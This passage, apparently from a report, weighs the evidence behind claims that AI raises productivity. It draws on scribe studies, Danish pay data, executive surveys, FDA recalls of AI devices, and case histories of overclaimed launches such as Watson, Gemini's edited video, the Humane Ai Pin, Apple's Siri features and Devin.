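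Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a two-year study of five American hospitals, which compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Scribe users spent 16 minutes less a day on documentation, a fall of 10%, and had half an extra patient visit a week. The extra visits brought in $167 a month per clinician, and work outside normal hours did not change significantly. Randomised trials of scribes also found fairly modest savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* describes a simulation in which a scribe cut documentation time by 69%. A company that advertised this figure would greatly overstate the savings a hospital could expect.

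Even a reliable time saving wouldn't prove that patients receive better care. In the pilot, one doctor mentioned scheduling a prostate exam and the scribe recorded that it had already taken place. Another doctor who trusted that note might never order the exam. Kaiser Permanente describes an accuracy check in which 35 of the scribe's transcripts scored an average of 48 out of 50, with few invented details. If an error affects one note in 50, a sample of 35 has only an even chance of including it. To show better care, researchers would need to track missed diagnoses, treatment errors or patients' health.

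### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI makes workers more productive, it may eventually affect their pay or their employers' hiring. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) looked for such effects in Denmark, where the statistics office can link survey answers to official records of earnings and hours. They used responses from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect early, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching.

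Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users with non-users before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022:

estimated effect = change in users' pay − change in non-users' pay

Comparing changes in pay removes any constant difference between the groups, such as chatbot users being better paid from the start. But the comparison is valid only if both groups' pay would have changed equally without chatbots.

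Humlum and Vestergaard found that two years after ChatGPT's release, the average effects of chatbots on pay and recorded hours were close to zero, with confidence intervals that ruled out effects larger than 2%. They also found no effect among daily users or people who reported large productivity gains. Staffing changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Early-career employment was falling in occupations exposed to chatbots, but the workplaces adopting them were not driving the decline.

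Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings, but too few changed to raise the average. Ambitious people may be quicker both to try new tools and to change jobs, which could partly explain the link between chatbot use and changing occupation.

These results count against claims that chatbots had already raised their users' pay or cut jobs at the firms adopting them. They are weaker evidence about productivity, because most users (85%) said they put the time they saved into other tasks, which can benefit an employer without changing anyone's pay. Humlum and Vestergaard had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether adopting firms earned more.

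A comparison with non-users also misses effects that AI has on both groups. For example, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of AI, mostly from monitoring and responding to students' use of it.

Humlum and Vestergaard described the economic impact as minimal in the 2025 version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The 2026 version keeps that conclusion but puts more weight on new tasks and changes of occupation. Its pay data end in December 2024, so it cannot show the effect of the much more capable agents people use now.

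### A day's work on Codex

OpenAI develops much of its coding agent, Codex, in a public repository. The research group Epoch AI used the repository to estimate how much more Codex's engineers produce with AI. It examined 7,524 changes to the code between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to write each change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate for each change and added these up for each contributor by day.

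In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days included at least 24 hours' worth of unassisted work. The figure a year earlier was 2%, but that was only about two days out of 101. It fell to 1% or less for the rest of 2025, then reached 5% in early 2026.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would build less or build differently. In a hypothetical case, an engineer spends an eight-hour day using AI to build an elaborate dashboard that would have taken 30 hours by hand, so AI appears to have saved 22 hours. But without AI, she would have spent the day making a simple table. The gain from AI is therefore the extra value of the dashboard over the table, which may be large or negligible.

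More code is not necessarily more useful, and nobody knows exactly how long the changes would have taken by hand. For a typical change, the highest of the three time estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. But a constant bias in the estimates could not by itself explain the rise. The data are good evidence that some engineers now produce much more in a day, but not good evidence of how much their employer or its customers gain.

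### Recalls of medical devices

A recall is a cruder measure than a time log, but it shows that a maker or regulator found a problem after a product went on sale. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) against the agency's recall database. Nearly all had gone through the 510(k) route, which does not require a prospective test on people.

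By November 2024, 60 of the devices had been involved in 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the maker was publicly traded.

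Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, which would fit the economic theory of premature launch. But large companies may have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate them, and the study can't separate these explanations.

It also does not prove that clinical testing would have prevented the recalls. Some makers may have run tests that the FDA's summaries did not include, and some recalls concerned physical hazards that a test of diagnostic accuracy would not reveal. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the figures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls*, which covers 903 devices, also links missing information about clinical studies to a higher chance of recall. The two studies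 probably cover many of the same devices, so they are not fully independent.

About 94% of the devices had no recall. They may have worked, but a device with a fault nobody has noticed would not be recalled either.

### Monitoring after launch

Outsiders often cannot check how well a product works because its seller holds the usage data and can choose which figures to publish. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated* (Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues, 2026) uses a scribe's editing data and lists Tandem Health, which sells AI scribes, among its authors' affiliations. The figure of 236,153 applies to the data on how clinicians edited their notes, while the evidence on time saved comes from 177 clinicians' own estimates. Such a study can be honest and useful, but a buyer could easily take the larger number as the evidence for time saved.

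Monitoring can reveal rare harms that short trials miss. Suppose a scribe makes a dangerous error once in every 10,000 notes. A trial of 5,000 notes would have a 61% chance of including none. Kaiser's doctors used their scribe about 41,000 times a week, so they would encounter about four of these errors in that time, though somebody would still have to recognise and report them. According to Permanente Medicine, quality checks during the rollout helped managers decide whether to continue and helped the vendor improve the product.

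Only continued monitoring can show how a product performs after its surroundings change. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Epic could not have tested its model under pandemic conditions before the 2018 launch. Monitoring can also show whether staff start ignoring alerts after months of false alarms, and whether a score threshold that works in one hospital fails in another. In the four health systems that tested Epic's second version, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100.

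Using a product can distort the records needed to judge it. Researchers usually count a patient as septic only if a clinician has ordered cultures and antibiotics. A sepsis alert may prompt those orders and so appear correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which suggests that this bias was small. They would have preferred to run both versions without showing clinicians the alerts, but the hospitals already relied on them for patient care.

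## Surveys: what users and executives say they gained

Usage records seldom show how valuable the saved time was, so researchers also ask users and managers what they gained. Researchers can collect these self-reports quickly and across whole economies, but the answers are estimates rather than measurements. METR's first trial showed that experienced developers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up at all, and managers have the harder task of judging its effect on a whole company.

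### Individual gains and company profits

In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey published its yearly survey of companies' use of AI. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* reports that 80% of respondents said AI had improved individual productivity, but most companies had not yet seen their earnings grow as a result. *80% of employees feel more productive from AI* (Loran, 2026) reports that 37% of companies see the gain in their profits.

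Use is still growing, mostly at large companies. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's own account of the survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

Workers may really be saving time that their employers have not turned into profit. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports that executives told Axios most companies had not worked out what to do after giving their staff AI tools. Workers may also be overestimating their gains. A survey that collects only opinions can't distinguish between these explanations.

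### Nine in ten executives report no effect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues put narrower questions to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the four national surveys. In the American and British surveys, recruiters confirmed the executives' identities by phone, and the executives were not paid. This matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors.

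About 69% of the firms used some form of AI, and 41% used language models to generate text. The executives rated how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years, with five options from a large fall to a large rise. At 89% of firms they answered "no effect", and more than 90% gave the same answer about the number of people they employed. Yotzov and colleagues wrote "over 80%" in an earlier summary, so news reports quote different figures for the same study.

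Nearly a third of the firms did not use AI, and they presumably had no effect to report. If every firm that reported an effect was an AI user, about one in six users (11 in 69) had noticed a change in sales per employee. Many firms may also have used AI very little. A firm counted as a user if it used any of several technologies, however rarely, and the executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The survey therefore shows that adopting AI had rarely changed sales per employee by the end of 2025, but it provides little evidence about firms that use AI heavily.

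### Why another survey found larger gains

For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US financial executives at almost the same time as Yotzov and colleagues ran their survey. On average, they said AI had raised labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025 alone, compared with an average of 0.29% over three years in Yotzov and colleagues' survey.

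Much of the difference comes from the wording. Baslandze and colleagues asked about output per worker. If the shop's support team answers 10% more emails with the same staff, its output per worker rises by 10%, but the shop's sales per employee stay the same unless the extra replies bring in orders. The shop's finance chief could truthfully report a gain in one survey and no effect in the other.

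Baslandze and colleagues also asked how AI had changed each firm's revenue and employment, and calculated a second measure of productivity from the answers:

implied gain = change in revenue due to AI − change in employment due to AI

This averaged 0.6%, a third of the gain that the executives reported directly.

| | Four-country survey | US survey, reported directly | US survey, implied by revenue and jobs |
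|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Past three years | 2025 | 2025 |
| Average gain | 0.29% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Firms without a gain | At least 89% | At least half | At least three-quarters |
| Expected gain | 1.4% over the next three years | 3.0% in 2026 | 1.8% in 2026 |

An average doesn't show how unevenly the gains were spread across firms. Suppose that 58 firms in 100 report no change in productivity, 30 report a gain of 3% and 12 report a gain of 7.5%. The average gain is 1.8%, although most firms reported none. These numbers are invented, but they fit the spread of answers that Baslandze and colleagues published.

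Weighting explains much less. Yotzov and colleagues gave larger employers more weight in three of the four countries, so their 89% is not a simple share of firms. Baslandze and colleagues counted each firm once, but when they reweighted their results to match the American economy, the reported gain fell only from 1.8% to 1.7% and the implied gain stayed at 0.6%.

Even the implied gain is twice the four-country average, and it came in a third of the time. Baslandze and colleagues left out executives who answered "not sure", which would raise the average if those executives had seen little effect. They also recruited some respondents through business associations and a university's alumni network. Nobody has worked out how much either choice affected the result.

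Baslandze and colleagues think that executives report larger gains than their revenues imply because sales take time to respond and don't fully reflect better quality. They compare this with the "productivity paradox" of early computing. In their data, the gain that executives reported for 2025 matches the one implied by revenue for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag. But the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives, who would have given the same answers if they had overestimated AI's effect in 2025 and expected sales to catch up. Company accounts for 2026 would be a better test.

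Firms that had invested in AI reported gains 2.4 percentage points higher than firms that had not. But among the investors, those that spent more did not report significantly larger gains for 2025. The implied gains were larger at firms that wanted AI to improve their products or reach customers. They showed no clear link with wanting to cut labour costs, so these answers give little support to sellers' promises of savings on staff.

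### What executives expect next

The executives in the four-country survey expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, nearly five times the effect they reported for the past three. American executives expected 2.3%, and those in Germany and Australia 0.9%. Even so, 60% of firms expected no effect. On average, executives thought AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7%, while American employees expected a 0.5% increase.

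Yotzov and colleagues trust these forecasts partly because executives have predicted their own firms' sales fairly well. In one of the national surveys, firms that expected ten percentage points more sales growth than others later grew about five points faster, so their forecasts were informative but overstated the differences between firms. Executives also have a much shorter record of predicting the effects of AI than of predicting sales.

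A software company would overclaim if it advertised the 1.4% forecast as a gain its customers already enjoy.

### Managers and technical workers

Philip Bunn, one of Yotzov's co-authors, warns that survey results depend on the question, the timing, which firms are chosen and who answers at each firm. People Matters describes a survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the company Section, in which 19% of executives said AI saved them more than 12 hours a week. Only 2% of non-managers said the same, and 40% of non-managers said it saved them no time. Executives may do more of the reading and drafting that AI speeds up, or they may be keener to see a project they approved succeed. A buyer who talks only to another company's executives could get a very different impression from one who talks to its staff.

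METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. It asked how much AI had increased both the speed and the value of their work, because people may use AI to do tasks faster that were hardly worth doing. The median respondent estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3.

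METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of these gains:

- Its own staff, who knew that developers in its first trial had overestimated their speed, gave lower estimates than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made them more accurate, but they may have overcorrected or had different work to do.
- Two of the questions should have produced matching answers. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to do last month's work should also say that, without AI, they would have produced half the value in one month. Many answers did not match in this way.
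- Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them, and it is confident that both had exaggerated.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The March 2025 estimate also relies on what respondents remembered a year later. Still, people who use these tools every day believe the benefit has grown quickly. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, although METR considers this weak evidence because nobody had to pay and it had to estimate their salaries.

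People who accurately report saving time may still not finish more work, because a later stage can limit output. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory comes up with four hypotheses a month and tests all four. With AI it comes up with six but can still test only four, so its backlog grows by two a month. The scientists could truthfully report saving many hours without completing any extra experiments. They may still benefit from being able to pick the best four ideas out of six.

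### The claim that 95% of organisations get no return

Critics of AI can overclaim too. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, July 2025) claimed that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" from generative AI. The report came out under the name of NANDA, an MIT Media Lab project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. It drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

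The figure appears to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI:

| Share of organisations | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

The 5% figure covers only tools built for a particular task, such as analysing contracts. The blogger Sean Goedecke infers from the report's notes that the figure is based on some or all of the 52 interviews. If it is based on all of them, 5% is two or three organisations. Three successes in 52 would give a margin of error from about 1% to 16% even in a random sample, and Challapally and colleagues did not choose the organisations at random.

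The podcast host Rob Wiblin points out that 80% of the organisations had never piloted a task-specific tool, so they could not have failed with one. Of the 20% that had, a quarter succeeded. This assumes that every percentage in the chart refers to the same group, which Challapally and colleagues do not make clear. Wiblin overstates the result by saying that a quarter of these projects "rapidly turn a profit". A project could count as a success by raising productivity alone, and the quarter is only two or three of about ten organisations.

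The definition of success also changes within the report. Beside the chart, a tool succeeds if users or executives have said it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. In the appendix, success means use beyond the pilot stage with measurable results, and the authors measured financial returns six months after the pilot. The summary describes the same 5% as tools that "reached production". Under the first definition, a tool that saved a little money, or took two years to pay for itself, could count as a failure.

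Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this objection soon after the report came out. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025) recounts that Werbach could find no support for the 95% figure beyond the narrower 5%, and that he noted a project deemed unsuccessful by this definition could still have had some returns. He called on the project to release its data or retract the report.

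Journalists changed the claim further. The headline of Estrada's Fortune story, *MIT report* (2025), included the claim that "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing", which replaced organisations with pilots and described a lack of return as failure. Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) applied the claim of failure to AI investments in general. BigDATAwire's *MIT Report Flags 95% GenAI Failure Rate, But Critics Say It Oversimplifies* (2025) described the 95% as pilots that never reach production. According to Wiblin, Estrada's story also gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 survey responses, which readers could not easily check because the report was available only on request.

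Kahn (2025), in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, blamed the claim for a sharp fall in technology shares that week, though the timing alone doesn't prove that the claim caused the fall.

Some of the report's other findings were much more favourable to AI. Fortune (2025) covered one in a separate story, that workers at more than 90% of the companies used personal chatbot accounts for their jobs. Challapally and colleagues did not count this as a return because they thought chatbots mainly helped individual workers rather than raising profits. They also described companies that saved $2 million to $10 million a year by replacing outside contractors.

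The authors had an interest in their diagnosis. They blamed the failures mainly on tools that do not learn or remember, named NANDA among the technologies that would help, and advised companies to buy such tools rather than build them. The advice could still be right, but a claim that AI fails can also help to sell AI. In rebuttal, Raynovich cites a database of more than 130 company case studies that report benefits, but admits that the database favours successes. Many of the benefits are also the companies' own claims.

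The finding that 89% of executives saw no effect on sales per employee does not confirm the 95% claim, because a company can earn a return on AI without selling more per employee, for example by spending less on contractors. If 37% of companies see a gain in profit, as Loran writes, the 95% claim is false for late 2026, though AI had improved a great deal by then. For early 2025, the interviews support the narrower claim that few of the organisations in a small, hand-picked sample had yet seen a large and lasting benefit from a task-specific AI tool.

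## Case reports: AI launches followed from claim to outcome

Unlike surveys, case reports can sometimes show how a company came to make a claim it had no evidence for, because they follow one product from its launch and may draw on leaked documents or the people involved. The same four questions apply to each case: what the company claimed, what evidence it had at the time, what users or testers found, and what the company did next. In some cases, participants have also described the pressure they were under.

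### IBM's Watson for Oncology

Watson for Oncology was software that recommended treatments for individual cancer patients. IBM said that it covered 13 cancers, that its advice drew on data from real patients, and that 230 hospitals used it, according to Advisory Board's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' treatments for cancer patients, investigation reveals* (2018).

IBM's published evidence mostly measured how often Watson agreed with doctors. In studies presented at a large cancer conference in June 2017, for example, Watson agreed with a panel of specialists at an Indian hospital on 96% of lung cancers and 81% of colon cancers. According to Cancer Health, the results astounded researchers. But agreement supports only a claim about capability. Watson changed nothing for the patient when it agreed with the panel, and the studies did not show who was right when they disagreed.

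That same summer, Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health, presented slides describing "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". The medical news site STAT obtained the slides, which he had presented in June and July 2017. According to *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, engineers and doctors had trained the software on a few hypothetical cases and the preferences of a few specialists. If so, IBM's statement about real patients was false, and at least one senior person there had reason to know it.

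Healthcare Dive reports that STAT found no deaths from the bad advice. It also quotes a scathing comment to IBM from a doctor at Jupiter Hospital in Florida, who said the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it in most cases. A hospital that buys a product for marketing has little need for proof that it helps patients.

IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation". The objection about timing is partly fair, since the slides were a year old and IBM had updated the software. But KFF Health News' *Supercomputer Watson Gave Erroneous And Unsafe Cancer Treatment Advice For Patients* quotes STAT's finding that specialists and customers identified the errors while IBM was promoting the product around the world. STAT's reporters had earlier concluded from interviews that IBM was rushing to bolster flagging revenue. In 2022 IBM sold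 much of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

### Google's edited Gemini video

On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which a person draws pictures, moves cups and makes hand gestures. Gemini appears to watch and reply aloud in real time. A Google spokesperson told the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson that the company had instead given the model still frames and typed prompts. Olson points out that the person's voice was only reading those prompts aloud.

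Google's evidence that day is unusually easy to inspect because the company published it. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, contains prompts like those behind the video. Gemini described a picture of a fist as someone knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after receiving all three gestures together with the words "Hint: it's a game", whereas in the video a hand silently makes the gestures and Gemini names the game at once. The prompts for the cup trick first gave Gemini a notation and two worked examples. Chen added that Gemini would not always get the answer right.

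The video did carry some warnings, according to the law firm Kelley Drye. It opened with the line "Sequences shortened throughout", and a note hidden under a "more" button said that Google had reduced delays and shortened answers. A link beside the note led to Chen's post. A viewer who read both warnings but did not follow the link would still have believed that Gemini could hold a live conversation about what it was shown.

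Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real" because the prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Even if every response was genuine, correct answers to still images and typed hints are not evidence that the model can follow live video. Viewers couldn't check this themselves because the most capable version, Gemini Ultra, was not due until the following year.

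Olson, a columnist, inferred that Google had "almost certainly" timed the announcement to exploit turmoil at OpenAI, whose board had briefly removed Sam Altman. Olson also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google had started a sales campaign to win over OpenAI's corporate customers. That report is better evidence of rivalry, but it does not explain how the video came to be edited.

The National Advertising Division (NAD), an American industry body that reviews adverts, later asked whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance and speed. Google agreed to unlist the video, so that it appears only alongside the post explaining how Google made it. The NAD did not rule on the claims, according to BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024).

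Google eventually built something close to what the video showed. In May 2025, 17 months after the video, Google (2025) announced that all Android users could show Gemini their surroundings through the phone's camera while talking to it, and that iPhone users were starting to get the feature. Any trust Google lost because of the video didn't keep people away for long. *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that Google counted 900 million regular Gemini users.

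### The Humane Ai Pin and the Rabbit R1

Two start-ups tried to sell AI gadgets meant to spare people from using their phones. Humane's Ai Pin clipped to clothing and projected text onto the user's palm. The Rabbit R1 was a small orange handset.

| | Humane Ai Pin | Rabbit R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Price | $699, plus $24 a month | $199, no subscription |
| Main promise | AI everywhere, with no apps to manage | An assistant that handles "most of one's digital errands" |
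| Sales | About 10,000 pins and accessories in four months | More than 100,000 units |
| Returns | More returns than purchases, May to August 2024 | Below 5%, according to the company |
| Later | Closed in February 2025 | Still on sale in 2025 |

In its launch announcement, Humane (2023) promised "uninterrupted usage and all-day battery life", achieved by swapping spare batteries. The *New York Times* reported that the founders launched the pin despite knowing that it overheated and had a short battery life, and that executives often chilled it on ice packs before showing it to investors and partners (quoted in Inverse). *The Humane AI Pin's laser display was so hot* (Tan) adds that the founders dismissed employees' concerns and said software updates could fix the heat. The prospect of an update made it easier to launch early, as the economic theory predicts.

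Friends and family who tried the pin before its release also raised concerns, according to The Verge, cited in MacRumors (2024). Days before the reviews appeared in April 2024, the founders warned staff to expect disappointment (The Star's *‘This is going to be painful’* (2024)). One reviewer called the pin the worst product he had ever reviewed, and others found that it often failed to answer questions or answered them very slowly.

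Humane had hoped to sell about 100,000 pins in the first year. Quartz reports that by June customers had kept about 8,000. Humane said the leaked sales data contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. It released updates, cut the price to $499 in October and warned owners not to use the charging case because of a fire risk. In February 2025 it sold parts of the business to HP for $116 million (Nolan (2025), in *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million*), less than half what investors had put in. The pins stopped working at the end of that month.

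Rabbit made a bolder technical claim in *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*, saying that its "Large Action Model" could learn to use any app by watching people and then repeat their actions "reliably and quickly". It also promised that the R1 would work with the most popular apps at launch. When the device arrived, it worked with four services, and critics called it closer to a prototype than a finished product, according to Fortune (2024).

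In *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils* (Lazzaro, 2025), Rabbit's chief executive, Jesse Lyu, says that Rabbit lacked a technology giant's money and time, so it had to "take our shot and move fast" to compete. Lazzaro thinks the same competitive pressure rushed Humane, which is plausible, but the article quotes nobody from Humane who confirms it.

By November 2024, Rabbit had released more than 20 updates, including a version of its action model that could work with any website. Lyu described this approach as the only way to build AI products, and complained that critics were comparing a new technology with a 20-year-old one (City AM's *Rabbit R1 founder defends ‘unfinished’ AI gadget*). His argument would be stronger if Rabbit had sold the R1 as an experiment.

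TechRadar's *rabbit returns* reports that Lyu put the return rate at under 5%, which he treats as a sign that owners were satisfied. But people may not bother to return a $199 gadget they have stopped using. A better test would be how many owners still used it after six months, and for what. In late 2025, Rabbit's employees said the company had not paid them for months, according to Tom's Guide's *What's next for Rabbit?*

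### Apple's Siri features, from 2024 to 2026

At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple showed its voice assistant, Siri, using an iPhone user's emails and messages to answer her questions about her mother's flight and lunch plans. Apple advertised such features on its website and in a television commercial with the actor Bella Ramsey, and promoted them again when it released the iPhone 16 that September (MacRumors, *Siri Settlement Approved*, 2026; Fortune, 2026).

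Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* recounts a later Bloomberg report that the new Siri was a "barely working prototype" when Apple began promoting it. Buyers had no Siri feature to test. Apple delayed the features in March 2025, and customers sued within weeks. The National Advertising Division separately concluded that Apple had wrongly suggested the new Siri was "available now".

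Apple could instead have presented the features as a forecast, though a barely working prototype would have been weak grounds for one.

The customers alleged that Apple had advertised features that did not exist in order to sell more iPhones (AFP, *Apple agrees to $250 million settlement over AI Siri claims*, 2026). Apple releases new iPhones every September, so it had a date to meet, but no court has ruled on the alleged motive.

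Apple agreed to pay $250 million, and the judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in July 2026. The Next Web reports payments of $25 to $95 per device for roughly 36 million American owners who bought eligible phones between June 2024 and March 2025. Paying each of them even $25 would cost $900 million, so the settlement can cover these payments only if most owners don't file claims. The deadline for claims is 21 December 2026 (CBS News' *Apple settlement offers eligible iPhone owners up to $95*). The final approval hearing is on 24 February 2027, and payments will begin several months later, according to MacRumors (2026).

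When the customers asked the court to approve the deal, they also counted free future AI updates among its benefits, in effect treating late delivery as part of the compensation (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*).

Apple delayed the new Siri again, missing a February 2026 target reported by Bloomberg. Wccftech's *Apple Pays Quarter Of A Billion Dollars For Overpromising And Underdelivering*, which cites that report, describes the new Siri as built on a customised version of Google's Gemini. Apple announced it as "Siri AI" in June 2026, two years after the first demonstration.

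This second launch needs checking as the first did, and Apple's own demonstration is a fair test. A tester could load phones with realistic emails and messages, ask Siri AI about a relative's flight and lunch plans, and count how often it gets both right. A high score would show that Apple had delivered the capability, but too late for people who chose an iPhone 16 because of the advert.

### Builder.ai

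Builder.ai, a London company, sold custom apps and said that an AI assistant called Natasha helped design and assemble them. Under its earlier name, Engineer.ai, it had claimed that customers could make more than 80% of an app in about an hour. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that human engineers were doing most of the work. A former executive alleged in a lawsuit that the founder, Sachin Dev Duggal, had told investors the product was 80% complete when development had barely begun.

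Investors kept backing Builder.ai after the reports, and it raised more than $450 million in total, including from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. In 2025, Bloomberg reported that the company's 2024 sales were about a quarter of the $220 million it had led lenders to expect. A lender seized most of the company's cash in May, and it entered insolvency.

Many people online then described Builder.ai as 700 Indian engineers pretending to be an AI. Former employees told Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer*, that this was wrong, and that a small team had built real AI tools while outside developers openly wrote customers' apps. The evidence for AI washing is therefore stronger for 2019 than for 2025. Debt and overstated sales brought the company down, and a company with excellent AI could have had both.

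### ChatGPT, a launch with few promises

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In its announcement, the company asked for feedback and warned that the chatbot sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. OpenAI did not claim that users would save time or do better work, and it had no evidence that they would.

ChatGPT's users found their own reasons to come back. The commentator Bouchard gives the commonly cited figures of one million users in five days and 100 million in two months. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on 1 February 2023. By December 2025 it was reporting 800 million weekly users, according to Fortune (2025).

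Evidence of a benefit followed within months, when the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang released an experiment in March 2023 in which 453 professionals did short writing tasks suited to their jobs. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and evaluators rated their work 18% higher. The tasks were self-contained and needed little fact-checking, so they favoured a tool that wrote well but made things up. Still, paying for the tool's help with routine writing before the study appeared was probably reasonable.

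Participants have described competitive pressure in this case too. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was developing a chatbot and wanted to release one first. A company can therefore rush a launch to beat a rival without overclaiming.

Whether the launch was premature is harder to judge. Bareis thinks it was, because the public did the testing. In the launch's defence, OpenAI had warned people what might go wrong, and they could try ChatGPT for free, whereas trying an Ai Pin cost $699. But a warning protects only people who read it and act on it, and an invented answer can harm someone who never used the chatbot.

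### Devin and the growth of coding agents

On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as "the first AI software engineer". Its evidence was a test on SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects. Devin solved 79 of 570 problems without help, or 13.86%, against 1.96% for the best earlier system. This was a large advance, and Cognition published the figure, but Devin still failed on about six in seven problems.

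Cognition also said that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a freelancing website, and showed one in a video. In April the programmer Carl Brown compared the video with the original job advert. He found that Devin had not delivered what the customer asked for and had spent time fixing bugs in code it had written.

Cognition opened Devin to general customers in December 2024 at $500 a month. In January 2025, three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research company, reported on a month of using it. Of 20 tasks, Devin succeeded at three, failed at 14 and gave an unclear result on three. The researchers could not predict from a task's description whether Devin would succeed, so they couldn't reserve it for the work it did well. The sample was small, and three successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 3% to 38%. Even 38% is well below what most employers would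 expect from an engineer.

In a November 2025 review, Cognition reported that customers merged 67% of Devin's proposed code changes into their software, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition said Devin did well on clearly specified tasks that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, but still could not handle an ambiguous project alone. The product was stronger than the one Answer.AI had tested, and Cognition's description of it was more modest than at launch.

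The merge rate has weaknesses as evidence. Cognition calculated it from its own records, customers may have learned to give Devin easier tasks, and a merged change can still take more time to review than it saved.

Sceptics were wrong to conclude from Devin's early failures that coding agents would never work. But Cognition still overclaimed in March 2024, because its own test did not support the title it gave Devin.

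Cognition announced with the launch that it had raised $21 million. The timing does not show why Cognition chose those words, though start-ups have an interest in impressing investors.

### What cases can and cannot show

Case reports are good at revealing what people knew. Documents and insiders suggest that people at the companies behind Watson, the Ai Pin and the first Siri adverts had all seen signs of failure, which is worse than not having tested the products properly. No experiment on buyers or analysis of adverts could have found this. Cases can also correct overly simple explanations of motive, since Lyu is the only executive here who publicly gave competition as the reason for launching an unfinished product.

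They can't show how often launches go wrong, because reporters do not choose them at random. A $699 gadget that overheats makes a good story, while accounting software that saves a clerk ten minutes a day does not. The share of failures among the cases people hear about is

f × a / (f × a + (1 − f) × b)

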